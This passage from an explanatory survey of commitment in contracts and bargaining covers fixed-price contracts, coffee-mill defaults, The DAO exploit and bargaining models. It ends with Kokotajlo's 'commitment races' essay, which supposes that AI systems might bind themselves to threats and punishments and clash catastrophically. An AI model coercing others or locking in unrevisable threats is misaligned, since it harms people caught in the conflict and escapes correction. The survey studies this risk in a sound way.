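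Fixed unit prices also give contractors a way to profit from mistakes in the plans. Suppose the contractor in the illustration expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk than the state estimated. By bidding $26.60 for asphalt and $5 for sidewalk, the contractor keeps the total bid at $715,250 but collects $20,000 more in the end. Bajari and colleagues found that this practice had only a modest effect on bids compared with adaptation costs. The state can reject a bid that looks too lopsided and can reopen a unit price if the quantity is off by 25 percent or more.

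### Coffee mills that break their contracts

A party can also abandon a contract that has become unprofitable. Hart (2009) argues in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* that a fixed price works well in normal times, but that one side will try to escape it when values or costs become unusually high or low. Tying the price to an index reduces the temptation.

Blouin and Macchiavello examined this temptation in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, using the records of a lender that made 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before each harvest, the mills sold coffee to foreign buyers for later delivery and borrowed against these contracts to pay farmers. Some contracts fixed the price at signing. Others set it at the world price on delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount. If the world price rose sharply before delivery, a mill with a fixed price could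 earn more by selling the coffee to someone else, while a mill with an indexed price had nothing to gain from doing so.

Blouin and Macchiavello measured price surprises by comparing the world price at delivery with the price expected in futures markets when the parties signed. An unexpected rise of 10 percent increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 12.7 percent, but had no detectable effect on defaults on indexed contracts.

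A rise in world prices could also make mills default by raising what they had to pay farmers. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid for their coffee. Defaults on fixed-price contracts were about 12 percentage points more common when delivery was due the week after a sudden price rise rather than the week before. They conclude that between 42 and 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. Almost all the defaulting mills they traced were still in business years later.

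The records came from the lender, so they did not show directly whether a mill had delivered its coffee. Blouin and Macchiavello mainly counted a contract as broken if the loan was unpaid or at least 90 days late. This measure misses mills that sold elsewhere but repaid on time, and includes some that were late for innocent reasons, but the pattern was similar under other definitions. Mills and buyers also chose their own type of contract, so the mills with fixed prices may already have been different. This matters less for the comparison of adjacent weeks, in which every contract had a fixed price.

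A strategic default mostly moves money from the buyer to the mill, because the coffee is still sold. The larger losses arise before any default, because buyers and lenders expect defaults. Buyers offer fixed prices mainly to mills that have a lot to lose from a damaged relationship, and even those mills may get smaller contracts and loans than they could use. Other mills must accept indexed prices and bear the risk of a price fall. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the median mill would produce 19.7 percent more if contracts were perfectly enforceable. This estimate is less certain than the default rates, because it comes from a model in which they had to infer how much each mill valued its relationships.

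The mills had a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, and would have gained from being more firmly bound. These contracts were not too rigid, unlike the fixed price of 50 that blocked a worthwhile trade.

### The DAO

In 2016, a group of programmers set up an investment fund whose rules nobody could break, because a computer program carried them out. The fund, called The DAO (for "decentralized autonomous organization"), ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly keep a record of payments in a currency called ether. Ethereum can also store smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when their conditions are met. Investors put about 12 million ether into The DAO, then worth roughly $150 million, and were to vote on how to spend it. Under the fund's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

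An investor who wanted to leave The DAO could move their share into a new fund. The DAO's program transferred the share, then paid the investor any reward they were owed, and only then set their balance to zero. But the investor could be another program, which would start running when the reward payment reached it. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used such a program to request another transfer before the first had finished. The DAO checked the balance, found it unchanged and transferred the same share again. By repeating this, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of The DAO's holdings.

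Highway engineers who find unstable ground can negotiate a change with the contractor. The DAO's investors had no comparable way to stop the attack, because nobody can edit a program once it is on Ethereum. They could vote to move the fund's money to a new program, but a vote took at least two weeks and the attack took hours. The code had always allowed the attacker's withdrawals, and the attack happened because someone noticed this, not because outside conditions had changed since the investors put their money in.

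Another of the fund's rules gave them time to respond, because money in a newly separated fund, including the attacker's, had to stay there for about four weeks. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's users then argued about whether to intervene. Supporters wanted to return the money to the investors, while opponents replied that the network was valuable because it carried out programs as written, and that one exception would lead to others.

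On July 20, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a program that paid refunds. The switch changed the record of who owned the money but left The DAO's code as it was. A minority refused to switch and continued the original record, in which the attacker kept the ether. That network still exists as Ethereum Classic. The rescue was possible only because so many people agreed to it, and they would be unlikely to do so for an ordinary contract between two parties.

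Many developers now make their smart contracts upgradeable, commonly by using two programs. Users deal with a permanent one, called a proxy, which holds the money and follows instructions stored in the other. An administrator can fix a mistake by pointing the proxy to new instructions, but could also change the terms for personal gain or have the password stolen. Some projects therefore require a vote or a waiting period before any change takes effect, so that users who object have time to withdraw their money. A fix delayed long enough to protect users this way would have come too late to stop the attack on The DAO.

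## Incompatible commitments in bargaining

Two parties can bind themselves into an impasse even if both have the facts right and nothing changes afterwards, as the company and the house seller did when their letters crossed. Schelling described this danger informally. Later economists asked whether rational bargainers would knowingly take this risk, and their answers depend mainly on what they assume about backing down.

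### Not knowing who can back down

Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two players divide a surplus of, say, 100 by simultaneously announcing demands. If the demands add up to more than 100, each player privately learns their own revocation cost, then chooses whether to stick to the demand or back down. A player who backs down while the other sticks gets what the other's demand leaves, minus the revocation cost. If both stick, both get nothing.

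When the players make their demands, they know only the probability of each possible cost of backing down. In the simplest version, the cost is either zero or more than the entire surplus, so a player with the high cost never backs down. Each player independently has the high cost with probability q.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a version in which players who both back down share whatever is left over equally. Suppose q is 0.2 and both players plan to demand 50. If A demands 60 instead and B has no revocation cost, B backs down, because that gives B 44 on average, compared with 40 for sticking. If A has no revocation cost either, A can also back down and loses nothing by having tried. Over all combinations of costs, A averages 52.8 by demanding 60, compared with 50 for the even split, so the 4 percent chance that neither can back down and both get nothing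 is too small to deter A.

Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse whenever q, the probability that a player has a high cost of backing down, is below one half. In one equilibrium, both players demand 100(1 + q)/2 and back down if their cost is zero. They reach an impasse if both have the high cost, which happens with probability q². If q is 0.2, each player demands 60 and receives 48 on average.

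If q is 0.8, the same formula gives a demand of 90 for each player. They reach an impasse 64 percent of the time and average 18 each. Neither can do better by settling, because the other's demand leaves only 10. When q is above one half, however, there are also equilibria with compatible demands. A player who expects the other to ask for 50 no longer gains by asking for more, since the other will probably be unable to give way.

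### Known costs that rise with the concession

A different assumption about revocation costs can remove the impasse. In Muthoo's *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic* (1996), both players know the costs from the start, and a large concession costs more than a small one. According to Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), Muthoo's players always agree, and a player's share grows with the cost of conceding each additional unit. A union leader who would lose her job over a large concession therefore gets a better deal for her members without a strike.

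In Dutta's own version of the model, a greedy demand can backfire because it leaves the other player little reason to back down. Suppose each player pays 1 for every unit conceded, and A demands 80, leaving 20 for B. Expecting this, B can demand 50. The two demands exceed the surplus by 30, so backing down would cost either player 30. B would end up with 20 − 30 = −10 by backing down, which is worse than the zero from an impasse, so B holds out. A would end up with 50 − 30 = 20, which is better than an impasse, so A backs down.

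Only splits that neither player can overturn in this way survive. If A pays a for each unit conceded and B pays b, these are the splits for which

b/(1 + a) ≤ B's share ÷ A's share ≤ (1 + b)/a

When both costs are 1, each player gets between a third and two thirds of the surplus. If A's cost rises to 3 while B's stays at 1, A gets between 60 and 80 percent. A's stronger commitment reduces B's share, but the players still divide the whole surplus.

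### Why moderate demands disappear

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that impasse can occur even when neither player has private information. In their model, each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus, for example evenly. If only one commits, that player gets what they demanded and the other gets the rest. If both commit to incompatible demands, they get nothing and still pay the cost.

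A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better whatever the opponent does. A rational player never uses one. If both players know that the other is rational, they can rule out the dominated strategies and check whether any others are now dominated. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives the argument in two steps.

The first step eliminates every commitment to 50 or less. For example, committing to 40 against a flexible opponent yields 39 after the cost, while staying flexible yields 50. Against a committed opponent, a flexible player gets whatever the opponent has not claimed. A player who commits to 40 cannot get more than this remainder, and causes an impasse if it is less than 40.

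After this step, any commitment the opponent might still make is for more than 50. Two commitments above 50 are always incompatible, so committing can help only if the opponent stays flexible. A flexible opponent accepts any demand, so there is no reason to make a moderate one.

The second step uses this to eliminate every demand between 50 and 100. A commitment to 70, for example, yields 69 against a flexible opponent and −1 against a committed one. A player could instead demand 100 with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay flexible. That averages 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 50 = 84.3 against a flexible opponent, and at least −0.7 against a committed one, so it is better in both cases. The same trick works against a demand of 60 or 90, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Two strategies are left:

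| | B stays flexible | B demands 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 0, 99 |
| **A demands 100** | 99, 0 | −1, −1 |

This is a game of Chicken with three equilibria. In one, A takes everything, and in another, B does. In the third, each player demands everything 98 percent of the time, so they reach an impasse 96 percent of the time and each gains only 1 on average. The even split is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 99 by committing.

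In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier working paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen stress that the players cannot reach an efficient compromise even though they are free to pay each other. The only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have almost complete authority over the other.

### Commitments that might not hold

Attempts to commit can fail, though the discussion so far has assumed that they succeed. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives the example of a government that justifies its position in climate talks by its country's low emissions per person. If new data show that emissions are much higher than expected, the government has an excuse to give way, and the other countries know it.

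Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other, and a player whose attempt fails becomes flexible. Let q be 0.8, and suppose A expects B to try to claim everything. If A stays flexible, A gets 50 when B's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, for an average of 10. If A also tries to claim everything, there are four possibilities:

| | Probability | A's share |
|---|---|---|
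| **Both attempts succeed** | 64% | 0 |
| **Only A's succeeds** | 16% | 100 |
| **Only B's succeeds** | 16% | 0 |
| **Both fail** | 4% | 50 |

A now averages 18, or 17 after the cost of trying, which is better than staying flexible. Trying is also better if B stays flexible, since A then averages 89 instead of 50. The same is true for B, so both try to claim everything, and they reach an impasse if both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q², or 0.64.

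Making commitments less reliable can make impasse more likely. When commitments always hold, A has no reason to commit if B is sure to demand everything, so one side can get what it demands without an impasse. When B's attempt to commit may fail, A wants to be committed in case it does. The possibility of failure eliminates both equilibria in which one side gives way. The players get an average of 17 each, when they could have had 50 each by staying flexible.

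This result requires the cost of committing to be low. In the example, the cost must be below 50q(1 − q), which is 8 when q is 0.8 but only about 0.5 when q is 0.99. If commitments are nearly certain to succeed and the cost is 1, a player who expects the other to commit would prefer to stay flexible. Miettinen (2022) reviews this literature in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* and describes its key finding as the possibility that costly commitments with uncertain success make inefficiency unavoidable.

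The model also ends after one round, so an impasse destroys the surplus for good. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let bargaining continue. Commitments lapse at random times, and players who have lost theirs can make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, in which each player delays agreement while waiting for the other's commitment to lapse.

### When sticking to a demand is a choice

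Dutta (2011) challenges the assumption that a commitment succeeds with a fixed probability. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a demand for 100 is as likely to fail as a demand for 60, and as likely to make the opponent hold out. Real negotiators usually choose whether to back down, and what they have been offered affects their choice.

Dutta also argues that revocation costs often become public soon after the parties make their demands. In India, the activist Anna Hazare and the government took incompatible positions on an anti-corruption bill. At first, nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then made it obvious that the government had less to lose by backing down than Hazare, who would lose credibility with a huge following, and the government gave way.

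Making costs public does not remove the risk of impasse if they can only be zero or prohibitive. A player's willingness to back down then need not depend on the demands, so the model can behave much like one with a fixed probability of success. Dutta gets a different result when costs can take any value in between and each player observes them with a very small error.

Suppose both players face the same revocation cost, A demands 80, and B demands 60. A would get 40 by backing down and B would get 20, before subtracting the cost. If the cost is above 40, neither backs down. If it is between 20 and 40, only A can gain by backing down, so A does.

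When the cost is below 20, either player could gain by backing down if the other stuck. With perfect information, there would be two equilibria, one in which A gives way and one in which B does. The small errors remove the second. Suppose the true cost is just below 20. A can't tell whether B has observed a cost just above 20, in which case B would certainly stick, so backing down is the safer choice for A. B can work this out, and therefore sticks. The same reasoning then applies at slightly lower costs, and so on down to zero. So if either player gives way, it is A, who has the larger demand.

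A would have done better to ask for 40 at the start and avoid the revocation cost. If the two demands are almost equal, each player wants to ask for slightly less than the other, so that the other has to give way. Any pair of incompatible demands gives at least one player one of these two reasons to change their demand, and Dutta proves that the players never reach an impasse if they choose their demands without randomising. When the players' revocation costs are independent, he can rule out impasse only if those costs tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution, which makes every value in a range equally likely.

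Which model is more realistic depends on why commitments fail. A fixed probability is reasonable if an outside event, such as the publication of emissions data, decides whether a government can back down, but less so if a leader weighs an offer against the anger of supporters. Dutta's result also may not hold if the players have precise information. He gives an example in which impasse returns when they observe a shared cost without error.

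### When bargaining continues

In a later model, Dutta lets players who fail to agree make new demands in the next round. Both players know the revocation costs, which rise with the size of the concession. The players are impatient, and a player's discount factor is the value today of one unit received in the next round.

Some equilibria involve delay, with extreme demands that soften over time. The length of this delay is limited because, if the players expect a long impasse, one of them can make a somewhat milder demand that the other would rather accept than wait. If the players can drop any plan that would leave both worse off, they agree immediately.

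For these players, raising both revocation costs narrows the range of possible agreements. If the costs rise without limit while keeping the same ratio, only one division remains. With a and b as the players' costs for each unit conceded, and δ as the discount factor, it satisfies

B's share ÷ A's share = (b/a) × (1 − δ of A)/(1 − δ of B)

If the players are equally patient and A's cost is twice B's, A gets two thirds. If A's cost is still twice B's but A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.9, A gets 80 percent. This division matches a bargaining solution that the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, in which the parties' gains are in a fixed proportion.

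The model makes a precise prediction only if the players can back down. If they cannot, it becomes a repeated version of the Nash demand game, in which incompatible demands end the round. That game has a vast number of equilibria, and in some of them the players never agree. The option to back down can therefore help the players settle even if it would hurt them so much that nobody uses it, because it determines which demands are too greedy.

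### Precedents and fair demands

Pei studies two players who repeatedly bargain over a new surplus, as business partners do when they divide each year's profits. In each period, each player can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus as they did the last time they agreed. Each player values additional units less the more they already have, so an even split gives the greatest total benefit.

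If past agreements had no effect on the default division, the dominance argument would apply in every period, and neither player would commit to anything less than the whole surplus. When past agreements do affect the default, Pei proves that there are equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period, provided they are patient enough and the direct payoff loss from committing is small enough. This is surprising because a player who wins everything today also gets a better default for the future, which seems likely to make the problem worse.

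In these equilibria, committing to half protects a player from having to accept a bad precedent. If both players were certain to commit to half, either could stay flexible and avoid the cost of committing. But if one player often stayed flexible, the other would demand everything. So each player usually commits to half, but occasionally stays flexible or demands everything. Because a bad precedent can last a long time, even a small chance that the other will demand everything is enough to make patient players commit to half.

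The commitments in these equilibria are as rigid as those in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, but they are rarely incompatible. Pei's proof does not show that real players would reach such an equilibrium. The same model also allows much worse behaviour. For example, once one player has won the whole surplus, both may demand all of it almost every time.

### When everyone has to agree

Miettinen and Vanberg ask how the voting rule affects commitments in groups of three or more. In each round, every party can commit publicly to a smallest share it will accept. Each commitment holds with a fixed probability, and a party whose commitment fails can accept less. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. The proposer's own commitment no longer matters. If the proposal is rejected, they try again in the next round, when the surplus is worth a little less to them.

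Suppose three parties divide 100 and must agree unanimously. Each commitment holds with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. In one equilibrium, each party announces that it will reject anything below about 49. Waiting for the next round is worth about 25.5 to each party today, so the proposer is willing to give 49 to one responder but not to both. The parties therefore agree only if at least one responder's commitment fails, which has a 36 percent chance in each round. Because of the delay, each party's expected gain is about 28 instead of 33.

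No party can fix this alone. For an agreement to be possible when both commitments hold, a responder would have to lower its demand to 25.5. But it could get 25.5 without committing at all, and lowering its demand would mean giving up the chance of getting 49 when the other responder's commitment fails.

Under majority rule with three parties, the proposer needs only one other vote and leaves out whichever responder demands more. Each party therefore has a reason to ask for a little less than the others. They undercut each other until nobody commits to more than they could get by waiting, and the parties agree immediately. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the same result holds in larger groups under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one party to agree.

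When agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium exists for any number of parties, and larger groups can face much longer delays. In the most aggressive equilibrium for a group of five with the same odds, the parties agree only if at least three of the four responders' commitments fail, which happens in 2.7 percent of rounds.

Unanimity does not always lead to delay. The three parties also have an equilibrium in which each demands 35, so the proposer can satisfy both responders and keep 30. A responder who instead demands 40 gains 5 if the other responder's commitment fails, but loses 5 if that commitment holds, because the proposal then fails. Demanding 35 is therefore an equilibrium only if commitments hold at least half the time, so more reliable commitments can make an efficient agreement possible.

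The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and the European Commission complained in 2019 that this had blocked important tax and single-market proposals for years. The model gives one possible reason why unanimity can block proposals, but by design it omits the main argument for unanimity, which is that it protects each member from being outvoted on an agreement that gives it nothing or makes it worse off.

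### Experiments with precommitment

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how people use commitments they cannot revoke. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over how to divide 12 euros. Each student stayed a proposer or responder for all 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so agreement gained the pair 10 euros.

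One group of students played the ultimatum game. The proposer offered a division, and the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In a second group, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not lower it afterwards. In a third, both players committed to minimum shares at the same time, then saw each other's commitments before the proposer made an offer.

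If players care only about money, a responder in the ultimatum game accepts anything, so the proposer takes all 12 euros. A responder who can commit first should demand 10, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros they could get anyway. When both can commit, any two demands that add up to exactly 12 are best responses to each other, and so form an equilibrium, as long as the proposer gets at least 2. Chlaß and Miettinen narrow this down by noting that a proposer gains nothing by committing, since they can wait to see the responder's demand and then claim the rest. Proposers should therefore not commit, and responders should again demand 10.

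| | Ultimatum game | Only responder commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted split (proposer, responder)** | 12, 0 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |
| **Typical behaviour** | Proposers offer about 40% | Responders demand 6 or slightly more | Both demand 5 or 6 |

Responders who could commit demanded 6.4 euros on average, and none demanded 10. They were much less aggressive than proposers in the ultimatum game, who had almost identical incentives. When both players could commit, proposers committed despite having no reason to. By the last rounds, nearly everyone in this group demanded 5 or 6 euros.

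Commitment made agreement more likely. By the end, pairs were 21 percentage points more likely to agree than in the ultimatum game if only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely if both could. In both cases, they captured almost all the available money in late rounds. Responders eventually earned over 2 euros more than in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same, so the responders' gains came mostly from avoiding impasses rather than taking money from proposers.

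In the ultimatum game, responders with the power to commit were much more restrained than proposers, and a simple preference for equal shares does not explain the difference. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people reward others for leaving them good options, or care about having equally many options. A responder who commits to 6 prevents the proposer from being greedy but still leaves room for a fair division, while one who commits to 10 leaves no such room.

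The results are encouraging, but they do not refute Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of frequent impasse. In their model, commitments sometimes fail, which gives each player a reason to attempt one even against an aggressive opponent, whereas every commitment in the experiment was certain to hold. An even split of a known sum is also an obvious agreement to settle on, and the students had 16 rounds to learn this. Parties who negotiate only once, or who disagree about what is fair, may find it harder to agree.

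In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose how firmly to bind themselves. Each responder picked a minimum acceptable offer and a cost of backing down from it, and the proposer saw both. Suppose a responder demands 6 but would pay only 2 to back down. Accepting an offer of 4 would still leave a gain of 2, so the demand for 6 is not credible. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make a demand credible, but responders often set it too low.

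Chen and colleagues also varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. This did not change what responders did, so they do not seem to have worried that the two commitments would conflict. Chlaß and Miettinen's responders, by contrast, demanded about 0.3 euros less when proposers could commit too. In an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), players could bind themselves by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Delegating helped the side that did it, but only one side could delegate, so there was no risk of conflicting commitments.

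In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, the students knew the size of the surplus from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether people avoid incompatible demands, but it cannot show how they fare when a demand turns out to be wrong for the circumstances. *Preemption or Wait and See?* considers that problem in theory, with two parties who can commit before they learn the size of the surplus or wait until they know it. Committing early risks a breakdown if the surplus turns out to be too small, but it is the best choice if the uncertainty is low enough. With more uncertainty, the outcome depends on how likely each size is and how much the parties dislike risk.

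In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1995) studies which bargaining strategies survive in a population. If the size of the surplus is certain, the winning strategy is to insist rigidly on at least half, so everyone splits evenly, much as the students in Jena learned to do. If the size is uncertain, more flexible strategies tend to survive too. But flexible bargainers are easy to exploit, so greedy bargainers also appear, and some of their negotiations end in conflict.

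## The pressure to commit before learning

Most models of bargaining fix in advance when the parties can commit. If the parties can choose when to commit, each may want to do so before the other, even if that means knowing less. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could lead to disaster. The essay is mainly about future AI systems that might bind themselves by rewriting their own code, but most of the reasoning applies to any agents who can make firm commitments.

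### How a race starts

The argument begins with agents who care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation came about. If such an agent learns that someone will punish it unless it gives in, it compares the two outcomes and usually gives in. It will also threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "cowards" and "bullies".

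Among such agents, whoever commits first gains, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel while the other driver watches. Each therefore has a reason to commit sooner than is best for all of them. Suppose two agents are dividing 10. An agent who rushes commits to demanding 8, and one who waits gives in to any demand it has learned of. If both wait, they split evenly. If both rush, there is a 60 percent chance that one of them, equally likely to be either, learns of the other's demand in time and gives in. Otherwise both are already bound when they find out, and both get nothing. Each then averages 0.6 × 5 = 3.

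| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each agent does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 3 instead of 5. But if the chance of a clash is above 60 percent, two agents who rush average less than 2, and an agent who expects the other to rush does better by waiting. The game is then a form of Chicken, in which the pressure to rush is weaker but a clash is still possible.

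Rushing to commit also leaves less time to think. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but expects them to stop too soon because committing first gives an advantage. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she had no way to bind herself to it. An AI system might gain the ability to bind itself while it still understands bargaining poorly, and a bad commitment could then last long after the system recognizes the mistake.

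### What "earlier" means

In this argument, "earlier" refers to what each agent knows when it chooses, not to clock time. Suppose B knows A well and predicts on Monday that A will commit on Friday to demanding 8. If B settles for 2, A has won the race even though B decided first. But if A commits on Monday and B commits on Thursday without having heard about or guessed A's commitment, committing first doesn't help A, and they clash.

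Learning about an opponent can be a disadvantage, as it is for a driver in Chicken who sees that the other driver has no steering wheel and so has to swerve. An agent that wants to avoid giving in therefore has to bind itself before it thinks much about its opponents. Thinking faster doesn't remove this pressure, because a faster thinker also works out sooner what others have committed to. Kokotajlo compares becoming an updateless agent, which keeps to the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, to making many such commitments at once.

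### Clashing standards of fairness

An agent can end up in conflict without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. When they meet years later, they go to war because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying.

His example uses two well-known rules for a fair agreement. The Nash solution is the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement. Suppose the first agent gets x. The second can then get at most 10 if x is 5 or less, and at most 20 − 2x if x is between 5 and 10. If they fight, both get nothing.

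| | First agent | Second agent | Product | Fraction of each agent's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50%, 100% |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 | 67%, 67% |

No division can satisfy both agents if the first insists on 6.67 and the second on 10. If the first gets 6.67, the second can get only 20 − 2 × 6.67 = 6.67, and if the second gets 10, the first can get only 5. They could settle on 6 and 8, which is far better than fighting, but each would see the other as taking more than its fair share and would have to punish it. They clash because each holds the standard that favours it. If they swapped standards, they would demand only 5 and 6.67, and could easily agree.

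Further thought might not settle which standard is right, because each has a principle behind it. If the first agent could never get more than 5, both rules would give the first agent 5 and the second agent 10. Allowing the first agent to get more does not change the Nash solution, which does not depend on options that nobody would have chosen. It does change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because the first agent now has more to give up.

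In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) produced a similar clash by training simple AI agents separately and then pairing them. In one game, the players chose between two options and got nothing unless they chose the same one. An agent trained to maximise the total prefers the option that gives one player 4 and the other 1, while an agent trained to avoid inequality prefers the option that gives each player 2. Pairs with different standards did much worse than pairs with the same standard. In games with only one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

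In another game, the agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one agent more than the other. A standard that values equality would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone. Some agents treated such moves as cheating and punished them, much as in Kokotajlo's story.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted several standards and could switch when they noticed that the other agent was following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. But when a flexible agent met a rigid one, it adopted the rigid agent's standard. Rigidity therefore gave an agent an advantage over flexible opponents, and this is the incentive that drives a commitment race. The experiment did not test such a race, because the researchers set the agents'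 standards and the agents could not choose when to commit.

### Reputation and resistance

Among people, reputation limits bullying. A child who hands over lunch money today may face more demands tomorrow, so resisting can be worthwhile even if the child gets hurt. Kokotajlo agrees that this reputational effect usually outweighs the gains from threats, and that damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. But he thinks AI systems could make harsher and more credible threats than people can, and that some would be hard to retaliate against. A system that does not expect to meet other powerful agents would also have little reason to build a reputation for resisting.

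Repeated dealings can even help a bully. If both sides expect from the start that one of them will forever punish any departure from its preferred terms, the other does best to accept those terms every time.

Firm commitments also help potential victims, who can bind themselves to ignore threats. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in 1984, in a passage that a reader quotes under Kokotajlo's post. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. The first becomes someone who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the second. The second escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening pointless. Then the first forgets this for a moment and threatens to set off the bomb unless the second hands over a coconut. The second ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Ignoring threats was the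 better gamble for the slave, but it ruled out giving in when the other made a mistake.

### Whether capable agents would see the trap

Kokotajlo argues that a highly capable AI system might still enter a commitment race, even though people can already see where one leads. He says the system may have to choose its commitments before it becomes that capable, and that even a system wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

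Some critics propose that an agent can escape this pressure by insisting on a fair share and rejecting unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If a fair share of 10 is 5 and someone demands 8, the agent could accept 60 percent of the time. The other side then averages 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, attributes a version of this proposal to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and argues that it does not solve the whole problem. The proposal deters only opponents who adjust their demands to it, and an opponent may have committed before learning of it. Such an opponent might reasonably have hoped to meet someone more likely to give in. In the example, demanding 8 is worthwhile if more than one in sixteen of the agents the opponent might meet would give in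 and the rest would accept 60 percent of the time. An agent that rejects unfair demands would then average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 against this opponent, compared with 2 for giving in.

The proposal would work if nearly all capable agents adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts that they would all converge on one way of bargaining, because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and AI systems with different histories may expect different opponents. Fair demands are less risky than greedy ones because more agents will accept them. He still thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as certain.

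### Knowledge and blindfolds

Another reader of Kokotajlo's post argues that agents who could truly bind themselves would be much more reluctant to do so than people are, because they would give up the freedom to respond to surprises. Agents who predict the future well would lose less by committing, so the race would depend on knowledge rather than speed. Kokotajlo agrees that knowledge matters but replies that it does not always bring power. An ignorant agent that commits to fighting unless it gets its way can beat a better-informed one that foresees the commitment and gives in.

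The two are partly about different kinds of knowledge. Learning how much there is to divide helps an agent choose a sensible demand, but an agent that tends to give in can weaken its position by learning what the other side has committed to. Ideally, an agent would learn how much there is to divide without learning about those commitments, but this is difficult because they affect how much it can hope to get.

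A blindfold can protect a driver in Chicken, but Kokotajlo argues that wearing one is also a commitment, because the driver then has to act on whatever they already believed. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to be watching the road, they can still crash.

### Taking time to think

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) challenges the idea that agents have to hurry to commit. In the post's scenario, artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe bargain by simulating each other. Each can wait to simulate the other until it has chosen its own commitment, so it can think for almost as long as it likes.

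Each side would then choose its demand without knowing the other's, and the demands could still clash. To limit the damage, the post proposes graded punishments. Suppose each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls below 51. Each punishment triggers more punishment from the other side, until each side's share x satisfies x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, which gives 47. A small overlap therefore destroys only 6 percent of the pie, but the losses grow quickly as demands rise. Each side gets 35 if both demand 55, 20 if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two thirds.

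The extra half point penalizes greedy demands. Without it, an agent that demanded 70 from another that demanded 51 would still get 49, so it would lose nothing by trying. With it, the first agent gets 28.

The post's author later lowered their estimate of the chance that the solution works to 75 percent, and three days after that reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who committed before they could know about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging anyone to make such demands, because the exception applies only to those it could not have influenced. But if agents add this exception, committing in ignorance becomes advantageous again. The author now defends graded punishment only as a way to stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

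### Before and after the programs are known

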